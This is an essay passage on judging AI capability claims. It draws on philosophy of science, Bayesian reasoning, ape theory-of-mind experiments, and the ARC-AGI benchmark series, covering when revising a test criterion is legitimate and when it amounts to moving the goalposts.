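Timing seems to matter in practice, even though neither probability depends on when anyone thought of A. *State of the field* describes a scientist who hides that she already has her data and then "predicts" what the data will be. Most people would call this dishonest, and the natural explanation is that she is pretending to have better evidence than she has.

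### Risky predictions

In 1919, Karl Popper told the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case at once, without having seen the child. Popper (1957), in *Science*, recalls realizing that the theory could explain anything. It could attribute inferiority feelings both to a man who drowns a child, because he needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, and to a man who dies trying to save one, because he needs to prove that he dares to attempt a rescue. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that stars near the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse, and finding no shift would have refuted it. Popper concluded that a success should count only if it comes from a risky prediction, one that people who did not know the theory would have expected to fail.

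The risk can be measured. *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) borrows an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl about two weather forecasts for a 30-day month. The first predicts rain on three days, and the second predicts rain on the third, fourth and seventh. Of the roughly 1.07 billion possible patterns of wet and dry days, 4,060 fit the first forecast and one fits the second.

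Popper's rule explains why a capability claim should be specific, but not why it should be made in advance. A list of three wet days rules out just as many patterns if someone writes it at the end of the month. His remarks about rescuing a theory are more relevant to timing. Supporters of a refuted theory can always add an assumption or reinterpret what they said, but he thought that doing so destroys, or at least lowers, the theory's scientific status. His successor Imre Lakatos judged such revisions by whether they predicted anything new. A criterion written in advance doesn't stop anyone from making these changes, but it lets everyone else see them.

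### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that the timing of a criterion can change how easily a false claim would have passed. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) sets two conditions for treating data as evidence for a hypothesis. The data must agree with the hypothesis, and the hypothesis must have passed a test on which it would very probably have done worse if it were false.

Suppose a model answers 360 of 400 randomly chosen questions correctly. A model with a true accuracy of 85% would score lower than this more than 99% of the time, so the claim that the model's accuracy exceeds 85% has passed a severe test. The claim that its accuracy exceeds 90% has not passed one, because a model with a true accuracy of 90% would do at least this well about half the time.

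Suppose a model is guessing, and a tester sorts its answers into 20 subjects. In each subject, the model has a 5% chance of scoring well enough by luck to look skilled. If the tester names one subject beforehand, the chance of a false success is 5%. If the tester looks through all 20 and reports the best, the chance is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, assuming the subjects are independent. The answers in the reported subject may be identical in both cases. Mayo compares this kind of search to the Texas marksman who draws a target around a cluster of bullet holes and calls it evidence of his aim.

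A tester who checks after each new question whether the score is significantly above chance, and stops once it is, will eventually get a "significant" score from a model that is only guessing. Rubin (2025) lists cherry-picking and selective reporting among the other practices that can make a test less severe, and researchers preregister their studies partly to prevent such practices.

Some hypotheses formed after seeing the data can still meet the severity requirement. If a teacher calculates the average of a class's exam scores and then states it, the statement is bound to fit the data, but a false statement of the average would not have fitted. A tester who knows that a model computes some parity function can work out which one from its answers. In both cases the data leave almost no room for error. A criterion fixed in advance matters most when there are many ways to find a success and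 few of them would expose a false claim.

### Overfitting

Real data contain errors and accidents, so even a good theory rarely fits them perfectly. A theory that fits too closely has probably treated some of the accidents as part of the pattern, which statisticians call overfitting. *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) suggests that accommodation, which means building a theory to fit data already in hand, is defective only when it fails to guard against overfitting.

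One guard is the Akaike information criterion, which balances fit against simplicity.

> score = log(probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the theory) − number of adjustable parameters

Suppose there are two explanations of which tasks a model passed. One has a single adjustable number, for task length, and gives the results a log probability of −20. The other has ten adjustable exceptions and fits better, with a log probability of −14. Subtracting one point for each adjustable part gives scores of −21 and −24, so the simpler explanation should predict new results better.

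Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny Predictor forms her theory from the first part and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator forms hers after seeing all of it. If both propose the same theory, or if anyone can calculate and compare their theories' scores, it makes no difference that Penny made predictions and Annie didn't. But if nobody else knows what the theories are or how the scientists built them, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, and Annie has no such evidence in her favor.

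Disputes over memorization resemble the case in which nobody can calculate the scores. The claim that "the model has memorized something broader than we thought" has no agreed number of adjustable parameters, and a critic can quietly widen "broader" each time the model passes a test. A record of correct predictions is the best available substitute for the calculation.

Machine learning has complicated this account. Some models fit noisy training data exactly and still do well on new data, which researchers call benign overfitting. *What is overfitting* (2021) points out that this is puzzling only to someone who expects simpler models to generalize better. If that expectation is unreliable, counting parameters is a poorer safeguard against overfitting than it seemed. Success on unseen cases then becomes more useful, because a close fit to old data is weaker evidence of whether a theory is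 good or bad.

### When only the content matters

*Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher, 1988) gave the name "predictivist thesis" to the view that evidence confirms a theory more strongly if it is discovered after the theory is proposed. The opposing view is hardest to defend against Maher's coin-toss example. One person watches 99 tosses, recites the results, and predicts that the next toss will land heads. Another person writes down all 100 results before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. Both predict heads on the hundredth toss, but only the second person seems worth believing. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10^29, so that person almost certainly has a reliable method.

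Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails. Both people will then predict tails for the hundredth. Anyone can see the pattern, so the early prediction gives little reason to trust one person more than the other.

The philosopher John Worrall thinks that whether the theory or the evidence came first doesn't matter at all once we know which data were needed to build the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of the wave theory of light, which does not specify the wavelength of light from a sodium lamp. Physicists can calculate the wavelength from the bright and dark bands the light makes after passing through two slits. The bands then support that wavelength, but only if there is independent evidence that light is a wave. *Prediction and accommodation revisited* defends this approach and argues that Maher found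 no scientifically significant way in which timing matters. By the same reasoning, if a critic uses a model's passing result to work out how much it must have memorized, that calculation is not evidence that the model memorized anything.

Colin Howson, another opponent of predictivism, attributes the apparent advantage of prediction to how much people believed each hypothesis at the start. Suppose two theories are equally probable, but one predicts a result while the other has an adjustable part that someone must set to fit the result. The adjusted version is only one of several forms the second theory could have taken, so it had only a share of that theory's probability.

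If everyone has listed the possible hypotheses and given each a probability, and knows how the result came about, these arguments succeed and fixing the criterion in advance adds nothing. But in debates about AI, people seldom state such probabilities before a test, and afterwards they can easily misremember what they expected.

### A pass, and the retreat to broad memorization

Suppose a model is about to be tested on altered problems, and an observer considers three explanations for its earlier scores. The model may have a general skill, or it may have memorized a narrow set of problems. It may also have practised on so many problems, including altered ones, that it will probably pass even though it can't solve other kinds. This last explanation is the charge of dense coverage, treated here as broad memorization. The observer multiplies how likely they think each explanation is by the probability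 of a pass if that explanation is true.

| Explanation | Belief before | Chance of a pass | Product | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General skill | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Narrow memorization | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Broad memorization | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

The products add up to 0.52, the overall probability of a pass. Dividing each product by 0.52 gives the beliefs after a pass. The calculation for a failure is the same but uses chances of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.2.

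After the model passes, a critic may switch from claiming narrow memorization to claiming broad memorization. The result is consistent with this claim and even makes it more probable than before. But the combined probability of the two kinds of memorization has fallen from 0.50 to 0.23, and general skill is still five times as probable as broad memorization. The critic must also expect the model to do well on more tests like this one, and the probability of another pass has risen from 0.52 to about 0.75.

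More tests of this kind will not help distinguish general skill from broad memorization. A pass has a probability of 0.8 under either explanation, so the odds between them stay at five to one however often the model passes, and their probabilities level off at 0.83 and 0.17. Van Dongen and colleagues measure the value of a planned test by how strongly its result is likely to favour one hypothesis over another. By that measure, these tests have zero value for deciding between the two explanations.

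A useful test would be one where general skill and memorization predict different results, such as a related type of task for which the developer had no practice data. Suppose a model with general skill would pass with probability 0.7, and a model relying on either kind of memorization would pass with probability 0.1. If the model passes, the probability that it has general skill rises from 0.77 to 0.96. If it fails, that probability falls to 0.53, and the probability of broad memorization rises to 0.32.

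An easier way out for the critic is to revise the starting beliefs. "I always thought broad memorization was the likelier kind", the critic might say, swapping the 0.4 and the 0.1. A pass then raises the probability of general skill only from 0.50 to 0.55. The arithmetic is correct, and the critic may be sincere, but someone with those beliefs would have given a pass a probability of 0.73. If the critic said before the test that the model would probably fail, the revision is not believable, but nobody can check this without a record made at the time.

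*Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* also points out that people should update on the fact that they observed something, including how it reached them. Suppose the developer ran five such tests and would have announced any pass. Even with narrow memorization, the chance of at least one pass in five independent tests is 41%. An observer who knows only that the developer announced a pass should raise belief in general skill to 0.65, not 0.77. This adjustment brings the Bayesian calculation closer to Mayo's concern about searching for successes, but the observer can make it only if they know how many tests there were.

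Mayo still disagrees with van Dongen and colleagues about what severity is for. They think it belongs in the design of a test, in the choice of specific and contrasting hypotheses, and does not change what a result means once the data are in. Mayo objects that comparing two hypotheses can make weak evidence look strong. A white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black, but it hardly establishes that 90% of swans are white. Likewise, the pass is eight times as probable under general skill as under narrow memorization, but only 3.3 times as probable as under the two kinds of memorization combined. Someone who left out the broad kind would overstate the evidence for general skill. The table may also omit other explanations, such as a fault in the test, and no calculation can correct for an explanation that nobody considered.

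### A failure blamed on elicitation

An enthusiast can do the same after a failure. Suppose an observer gives a probability of 0.5 that the model lacks the skill, 0.4 that it has the skill and the test's prompts will bring it out, and 0.1 that it has the skill but the prompts will miss it. The chances of a failure in these three cases are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.8. These are the numbers from the table with new labels, so after a failure the probabilities are about 0.77, 0.08 and 0.15.

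The failed test lowers the probability that the model has the skill from 0.50 to 0.23, although it also makes it more probable that the testers used the wrong prompts, as the enthusiast may argue. Repeating the test with similar prompts won't distinguish a missing skill from a hidden one, because the model would be expected to fail in either case. The enthusiast has to specify better conditions under which the model should succeed.

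Suppose a second team gets more time, better tools and permission to train the model further. The probability of a pass is 0.1 if the model lacks the skill, 0.7 if it has the skill but the earlier prompts missed it, and 0.9 if it has the skill and those prompts should have worked. Another failure would lower belief in the skill from 0.23 to about 0.07. A pass would raise it to about 0.70, in which case the enthusiast would have been right to complain about the first test.

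Someone can always propose a third team with still better tools. The excuse is reasonable each time only if the enthusiast had already given a substantial probability to the skill being so well hidden, which would have left less probability for ordinary prompts working. An enthusiast who was confident before the first test that the model would pass can have given only a small probability to a hidden skill.

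### Why expected belief cannot move

In 1631 the priest Friedrich Spee wrote that courts took an accused witch's fear in prison as proof of her guilt. They took a lack of fear as proof too, because witches were thought to put on a bold front. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses Spee's account in the essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* to introduce a rule of probability that this reasoning breaks.

> P(H) = P(H | pass) × P(pass) + P(H | fail) × P(fail)

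Here P(H) is belief in a hypothesis before the test, and P(H | pass) is belief after a pass. The rule holds because H can be true in two cases, one where the model passes and one where it fails, and the probabilities of these cases must add up to P(H). In the first example, 0.77 × 0.52 + 0.21 × 0.48 gives the original 0.50, apart from rounding. The possible rise and the possible fall in belief balance exactly when each is weighted by its probability.

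A critic therefore cannot dismiss a pass and also treat a failure as strong evidence against the model, if the two results seemed about equally likely beforehand. Suppose the critic gives the model a 0.50 probability of having general skill and a 0.52 chance of passing, and says that a pass would raise the probability of general skill only to 0.52. A failure could then lower it only to about 0.48. A critic who would respond to a failure by announcing that the model had been shown to lack general skill has inconsistent beliefs.

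The one exception is when a failure seemed very unlikely beforehand. A person can then give little weight to a pass and great weight to a failure. If the chance of a pass is 95%, a rise in belief from 0.5 to 0.52 after a pass balances a fall to 0.12 after a failure. *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the similar example of a universal law, where each case that fits the law adds slightly to belief in it and a single counterexample would destroy that belief. So people may predict which way their beliefs will probably move, as long as the possible changes balance when weighted by their probabilities. But a critic who relies on this exception has to admit to having been almost sure that the model would pass.

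The rule also limits how often anyone should expect to be surprised. In an essay written soon after GPT-4's release, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worried about people who become much more alarmed with each new model, even though they could have predicted that models would improve. He notes that nobody should think their belief in something is more than 50% likely to double later. If belief starts at p and has a chance q of reaching 2p, the average later belief is at least 2pq. That average must equal p, so q cannot exceed one half. A sceptic who gives general skill a probability of 0.10, and is fairly sure that next year's model will raise that probability to 0.20, should raise it now.

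A test can be worth running even though nobody can expect it to change their mind in a particular direction. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, cites a theorem showing that, before making an observation, a person should expect a decision made with it to turn out at least as well as one made without it. Suppose a buyer gains $100 if a model has general skill and loses $100 if it doesn't. If the probability of general skill is 0.50, buying without a test is worth nothing on average. Waiting for the test in the table and buying only after a pass is worth an average of $28, minus the cost of the test.

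### What both sides should write down

An evidential threshold includes more than a passing score. Each side should also state how likely it thinks a pass and a failure are, and what it would believe after each. If a middle range of scores would leave the claim open, as in the threshold for the ordering task, each side should give that range a probability too.

Suppose an enthusiast and a sceptic both accept the chances of a pass given in the first table. The enthusiast starts with probabilities of 0.7 for general skill, 0.2 for narrow memorization and 0.1 for broad memorization. The sceptic starts with 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1.

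| | Enthusiast | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in general skill before the test | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Probability of a pass | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Probability of a failure | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Belief in general skill after a pass | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Belief in general skill after a failure | 0.41 | 0.06 |

Writing this down may reveal that the test is too weak. If the two planned to accept the claim once both gave it a probability of at least 0.85, no number of passes on this kind of test would be enough. Broad memorization predicts the passes as well as general skill does, so the sceptic's probability for general skill can never rise above 0.67. They would need to add the test on a type of task without practice data. One pass on each test would bring the enthusiast to about 0.98 and the sceptic to about 0.88.

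## When changing the criterion is justified

Even if both sides write down their criteria in advance, they can disagree once the result is in. If the model passes, a sceptic may say that the test measured the wrong thing. That may be an excuse, but it may also be true. If a school uses a spelling test to find its best readers and then discovers that half of the top scorers cannot explain a simple paragraph, it should change the test, even though those pupils passed it fairly.

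Moving the goalposts means changing the criterion for a claim after seeing the result, without accepting what the old criterion implied. A school that stops treating spelling as evidence of good reading is not moving the goalposts if it admits that the pupils can spell and says what evidence it would now accept.

The school learned that its spelling test lacked construct validity as a measure of reading. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave this concept its standard form in 1955. A test of anxiety, for instance, has construct validity if its scores behave as a theory of anxiety predicts, perhaps by rising before an operation and falling after treatment. Cronbach and Meehl gave three possible explanations for a failed prediction: the test does not measure anxiety, the theory is wrong, or someone ran the experiment badly. The failure alone does not show which one is correct, so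 a critic who blames the test needs further evidence.

### Epicycles and Neptune

A false summit is a peak that looks like the top of a mountain until climbers reach it. *Summits and Goalposts*, a 2026 essay, applies the term to abilities that seemed sufficient for intelligence, understanding or friendship until AI systems had them. To distinguish false summits from moved goalposts, the essay uses Lakatos's comparison of how research programmes respond to failure. A progressive programme changes its hypotheses in a way that predicts something new, while a degenerating programme changes them only to accommodate the failure.

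The essay takes its examples from astronomy. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe added small circles, called epicycles, to the planets' paths to match what they saw, but the additions predicted nothing new. In the nineteenth century, Uranus departed from the path Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, calculated where that planet should be, and found Neptune there. Historians doubt that anyone kept adding epicycles, but the contrast does not depend on whether they did.

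Astronomers later tried the same thing with Mercury, which also strayed from its predicted path. They proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, but never found it, and Einstein's theory of gravitation eventually explained Mercury's path without it. Proposing Vulcan was still reasonable, because a search could show that it was not there. But Lakatos called a programme progressive only if at least some of its new predictions also succeeded.

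But he set no deadline for this, and allowed that a degenerating programme might recover. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that a scientist who may wait for a recovery can always wait a little longer. Someone who revises a criterion for AI can avoid this problem by setting a date by which the new prediction should come true.

People can also discover a criterion they already held. *Summits and Goalposts* describes a seminar on whether a text-only relationship with an AI could be a friendship, given that people have text-only friendships with each other. One student realized that those human friendships included an unspoken assumption that the friends would meet if one of them traveled nearby. Nobody had needed to state this assumption before AI companions existed.

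A criterion discovered this late should also be tested on people. Most people would call two pen friends in different countries friends, even if both were too ill to travel and would never meet, so the student's criterion has to be loosened to something such as wanting to meet. Critics of AI systems often skip this step. A proposed standard for "real understanding" that would rule out most adults cannot be what people meant by understanding.

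### What can a chimpanzee see that you see?

Ape researchers have had the same kind of dispute for decades. In 1978 David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, that is, whether they attribute mental states such as knowledge and belief to others. In 1990 Daniel Povinelli and colleagues tested whether chimpanzees would follow the better-informed of two people. Only one person saw where the food went, and then each pointed to a different container. The chimpanzees learned to follow the person who had seen.

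Critics accepted that the animals made these choices, but thought the animals might be responding to behaviour. Over many trials, a chimpanzee could learn that the person who stays in the room usually points to food, without any idea of what that person knows. This objection is hard to refute with more tests of the same kind. An animal can learn about another's mind only from what it can observe, so a critic can usually suggest a rule about observable behaviour that would produce the same choice.

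In 1998 the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed an experiment to address this problem. An ape would first wear two pairs of goggles with differently coloured rims, only one of which it could see through. It would then watch two people, each wearing one of the pairs, while somebody hid food. Because the ape had never seen people in goggles before, it could not have learned from watching them whose advice to take. If it took advice from the person in the see-through pair, it would have to be using its own experience of seeing.

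Katja Karg and colleagues ran a version of this test with chimpanzees in 2015, using screens instead of goggles. The chimpanzees learned by looking through the screens that one was transparent and the other opaque, although both looked opaque from where they later sat. They used this knowledge when competing with a person for food, but not when tested on whether they followed a person's gaze. Other researchers had argued since about 2000 that chimpanzees show more of what they understand when they compete, so this explanation for the mixed result existed before Karg's team ran the study.

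Fumihiro Kano and colleagues went further in 2019 by testing false beliefs with a similar barrier. Great apes watched a film in which a person went behind the barrier while someone else moved an object. Apes that had experienced the barrier as opaque tended to look where the person would wrongly expect the object to be, while apes that had experienced it as transparent did not.

Philosophers, among them Robert Lurz, replied that an ape might learn from the goggles only that it cannot respond to objects while wearing the opaque pair, and then expect the same of others. Lurz suggested further experiments to separate the two explanations. Heyes objected to an earlier eye-tracking study of false beliefs, on the grounds that movement and colour in the films might have drawn the apes' eyes to the right place. She suggested replacing the actor with an object that has no mind. When Christopher Krupenye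 and colleagues did so in 2017, the apes did not look where the first study's apes had looked.

The critics raised their standard more than once, but they also described experiments whose results could have counted against them, and other researchers ran several. The evidence that apes keep track of what others see is now much better than it was in 1998. The evidence that they keep track of what others believe is weaker, partly because researchers have had trouble repeating similar eye-tracking results with young children. A critic who thinks that no experiment could separate mind-reading from behaviour-reading should say so. The same argument would apply to children, and to most of the evidence adults have about one another's minds.

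### The first ARC puzzles

ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests, is a comparable case in AI. Its designers have twice replaced the test after models improved. François Chollet began the series in 2019 with a paper that defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By this definition, a program that needs millions of games to play chess well may be less intelligent than a person who has practiced for an afternoon and plays less well.

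To measure this, Chollet published puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing old puzzles should not help. The puzzles require no language, only basic ideas such as counting, shape and the persistence of objects.

Models did badly on the ARC-AGI benchmark for years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved 20% of the private puzzles. Developers then scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, but by early 2024 the best score was still only about 34%. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024), a report on a competition with a target of 85%, described the benchmark as unbeaten on December 5 of that year. It called ARC-AGI the most important unsolved AI benchmark because the test tried to measure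 generalization to new tasks, "the essence of intelligence".

About two weeks later, a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computing power. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost per puzzle at $200 for the lower score and $20,000 for the higher one. The higher score did not win the prize, which required entrants to publish their code and stay within strict computing limits. The version of o3 that OpenAI later released scored 53% at its medium setting.

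In March 2025 the designers released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, and said that the first one had several faults. They found that the entries to the 2020 competition, taken together, had solved 49% of the private puzzles, mostly by brute force, which means trying huge numbers of candidate rules until one fits. The organizers had also used the same 100 private puzzles in four competitions and revealed about 10,000 scores on them, so entrants could gradually have adapted to those puzzles.

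Chollet and his colleagues had recognised these faults before o3's success. They started work on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021, when no model was close to passing, and ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, wrote in October 2024 that brute-force search does not demonstrate intelligence. They also accepted part of what o3's result implied. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, January 2026) credits reasoning models with "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

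The early date of these complaints is also a reason to criticize the designers. If they knew that brute force could solve about half of the puzzles, they should not have told the public in December 2024 that the test measured the essence of intelligence. Readers of that announcement would not have expected a high score to be ambiguous unless they had also read the earlier material carefully.

### Practice on the second set

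ARC-AGI-2 kept the grid format of ARC-AGI-1 but combined several rules in each puzzle. Each puzzle was solved by at least two people from the general public, and on average 75% of attempts at a puzzle succeeded. The released version of o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2.

By late 2025 models were improving quickly, and the designers suspected that practice explained part of the improvement. They were making a specific version of the dense coverage charge. A developer can ask a model to invent millions of grid puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. The brute-force search then happens during training instead of during the test.

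The designers cited Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think as evidence. It received the grids as numbers, in a prompt that mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet in its written reasoning it called 3 green and 6 magenta, as the ARC puzzles do. The model had clearly trained on ARC material. That does not show how much the training helped, and Chollet and colleagues say they cannot measure the effect or tell whether developers intended it. One way to estimate the effect would have been to write new grid puzzles using kinds of rules found in no public set, match them to the existing puzzles for human difficulty, and compare the model's scores on the two.

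The next version tested something different. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small computer games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the controls and the goal. The designers made the private games unlike the public ones so that practice on the public ones would help less. When they released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%.

This score did not confirm that practice had inflated the results on ARC-AGI-2. Compared with the grid puzzles, the games also required exploration, a long memory and a choice of goals, and any of these could have caused the failures. Scoring was strict too. For each level that a model completes, it receives

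> level score = (number of actions in the human baseline / number of actions the model took)²

with a cap for levels that it finishes faster than people do. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. One that completes every level with five times as many gets 4%. Scores under 1% therefore showed that models were very inefficient or failed most levels, but not why.

### The dispute over the harness

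Within six months of the launch, a model scored nearly perfectly, but only with one of two harnesses. A harness is the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and may use during a test.

At first ARC Prize refused to count scores from specially built harnesses. It had asked researchers to build harnesses after seeing three of the public games, then tested them on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0.0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses mostly reflect the intelligence of the people who build them, and decided to give every model the same short prompt and no tools.

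In July 2026 OpenAI objected that this arrangement had hidden what its model GPT-5.6 Sol could do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest part of the record of play once it exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarize old material instead of dropping it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

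The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this figure with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had just scored. The comparison is unfair to Opus 5 because its score came from private games, which ARC Prize describes as materially harder. But Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point. He still ruled out any harness built for the benchmark, but allowed general settings that every customer can use, provided testers report the settings and the cost.

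ARC Prize now reports two scores. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the Provider Adapter harness, it can also keep its private reasoning and use its developer's method of summarizing.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
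| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The November figures come from ARC Prize's *Results* and from *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal's (2026) news report on that year's competition. GPT-6 Astra's score depended more on the adapter than on the amount of reasoning. Across reasoning settings, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapter and between 17.5% and 62.7% without it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

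The right harness depends on the claim. People who played the games could remember what they had just been thinking, so a comparison with people is fairer if the model can remember too. A comparison between companies is easier to interpret if all their models use the same software. ARC Prize also believes that a future general intelligence should be able to manage with its own notes, and no model has yet met that standard.

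*ARC-AGI-3*, the test's launch paper, says that a system beats the test when it matches human efficiency on games it has never seen, averaged over all the private games. It also says that official scores will involve no harness, but it does not address the possibility that a general feature of a company's service could make a 37-point difference. Both sides could therefore appeal to the original rules. These required general settings, which OpenAI used, and the same software for everyone, which the testers used.

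### What the designers had predicted

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected people to remain more efficient than models, and thought that even a model that could finish the games would need many more actions to explore them. With the adapter, Astra instead used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize itself reported that its prediction had failed, and wrote that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

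Astra's result is more impressive than the phrase "human baseline" may suggest. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one. Players finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, in the figures for the 25 public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. The baseline for each level includes only the people who completed it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

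The run that scored 99.9% cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or $342 each, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per attempted game before bonuses. The launch paper had considered data, time, computing and risk as possible measures of efficiency, and deliberately chose to count actions. A sceptic who now argues that money was the proper measure all along should first accept that Astra passed on actions, and then name a price at which they would accept a pass on dollars. Prices have been falling, so the objection about cost may not hold for long.

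ARC Prize also says it made clear at launch that a perfect score would not prove that a system has artificial general intelligence (AGI). It issued this reminder after the result, which makes it weaker evidence than a dated forecast, but the reminder does have earlier support. In December 2024 Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI, and beating one test is never enough to meet that criterion.

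Chollet's criterion has its own weakness, because the result depends on how hard people look for tasks that are easy for humans but hard for AI. A small team may find none in a month simply because it is small. If a large team finds one after five years that nobody would otherwise have thought of, it is doubtful that failing it reveals much about an AI's general intelligence. A usable version of the criterion would state who is searching, with what budget and for how long.

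The designers have also revised their outlook. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues described machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" as science fiction. In April, *ARC-AGI-3* called them "still well outside our reach". Faisal reports that by December, ARC Prize was citing AI proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of the forced Navier–Stokes result as products of the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones. The January report had already identified innovation as missing, so ARC Prize did not choose this target merely to get around Astra's score.

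### Two verdicts on the series

*Summits and Goalposts* judges the ARC-AGI series progressive. It argues that each new version makes a testable prediction, like predicting where the next planet will be found, while a critic who only moves the goalposts adds denials to protect the conclusion that AI is not intelligent. The essay appeared when the best models still scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, and it predicted that a fourth version would also be legitimate.

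This is a little too generous, because the designers set out to write tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, so low scores at launch are largely what they built the tests to produce. Predicting Neptune was impressive because astronomers had no control over whether the planet existed. The designers have made better predictions than low launch scores. They held that enlarging language models would not be enough to solve the first puzzles without some way of adapting during the test. This held through the 10,000-fold increase in scale, and models began to pass only when they could reason at length. The designers were wrong about efficiency and said so. One confirmed prediction and one refuted one is a fairly good record by Lakatos's standard.

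Others mainly see a series of tests beaten by heavy optimization. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, from November 2025, concluded that newer methods were simply overpowering the original puzzles. The $20,000 cost per puzzle for o3 supports this view, as does some recent work with smaller models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built around an openly available model, that scored 75.56% on the public competition leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. Frieder attributes the result to many separate design and training choices, the kind of human preparation that ARC Prize wanted to exclude from its official scores.

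Optimization explains Astra's results less well. Astra used about half as many actions as people did, while a system that tried actions blindly would have used far more. Its notes also recorded each game's rules in a compact notation it devised during play. The remaining possibility is that OpenAI gave it a lot of practice on similar games. The launch paper described this in advance as a form of overfitting, and ARC Prize's account of the results offers no evidence either way. Testing Astra on games in an entirely different format would help settle the question.

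When the designers moved to the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, they at least kept the 85% threshold they had set for the grand prize in 2024. The best entry on those puzzles scored 24% in 2025. Faisal reports that four teams passed the threshold on the private puzzles in December 2026, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25%, and that the foundation paid out.

### Lowering the bar

Criteria can be loosened as well as tightened, although people usually accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts. ARC Prize loosened its criterion twice in 2026. In April, it changed the human baseline for each level from the second-best player to the median player. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice blindly, and the wrong choice could rule out the shortest solution. A lucky player could therefore set a baseline that skill alone could not match. The foundation published its reasons and estimated the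 effect at half a percentage point for both people and models. No model was then close to passing, so the change could not have turned a favoured model's failure into a pass.

The second change, adding the Provider Adapter harness, had a much larger effect and came after a company complained about its score. The change is defensible because the old software did delete the model's reasoning, and because ARC Prize publishes both scores. If ARC Prize had published only the higher score, readers would have seen a rise from 7.8% in July to 99.9% in September without learning that part of it came from a change in the test.

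A threshold is easiest to lower when nobody has stated it. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has bet publicly on what AI will not be able to do, disputed this. That same month ARC Prize called Astra a step change but said it was not claiming that the model was AGI. ARC Prize uses the term for a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Many other people would apply it to a system that does most office work. The same model can meet one of these definitions and fail the other, so an announcement that AGI is or isn't here conveys little until the speaker defines the term, preferably with a definition they used before the latest models came out.

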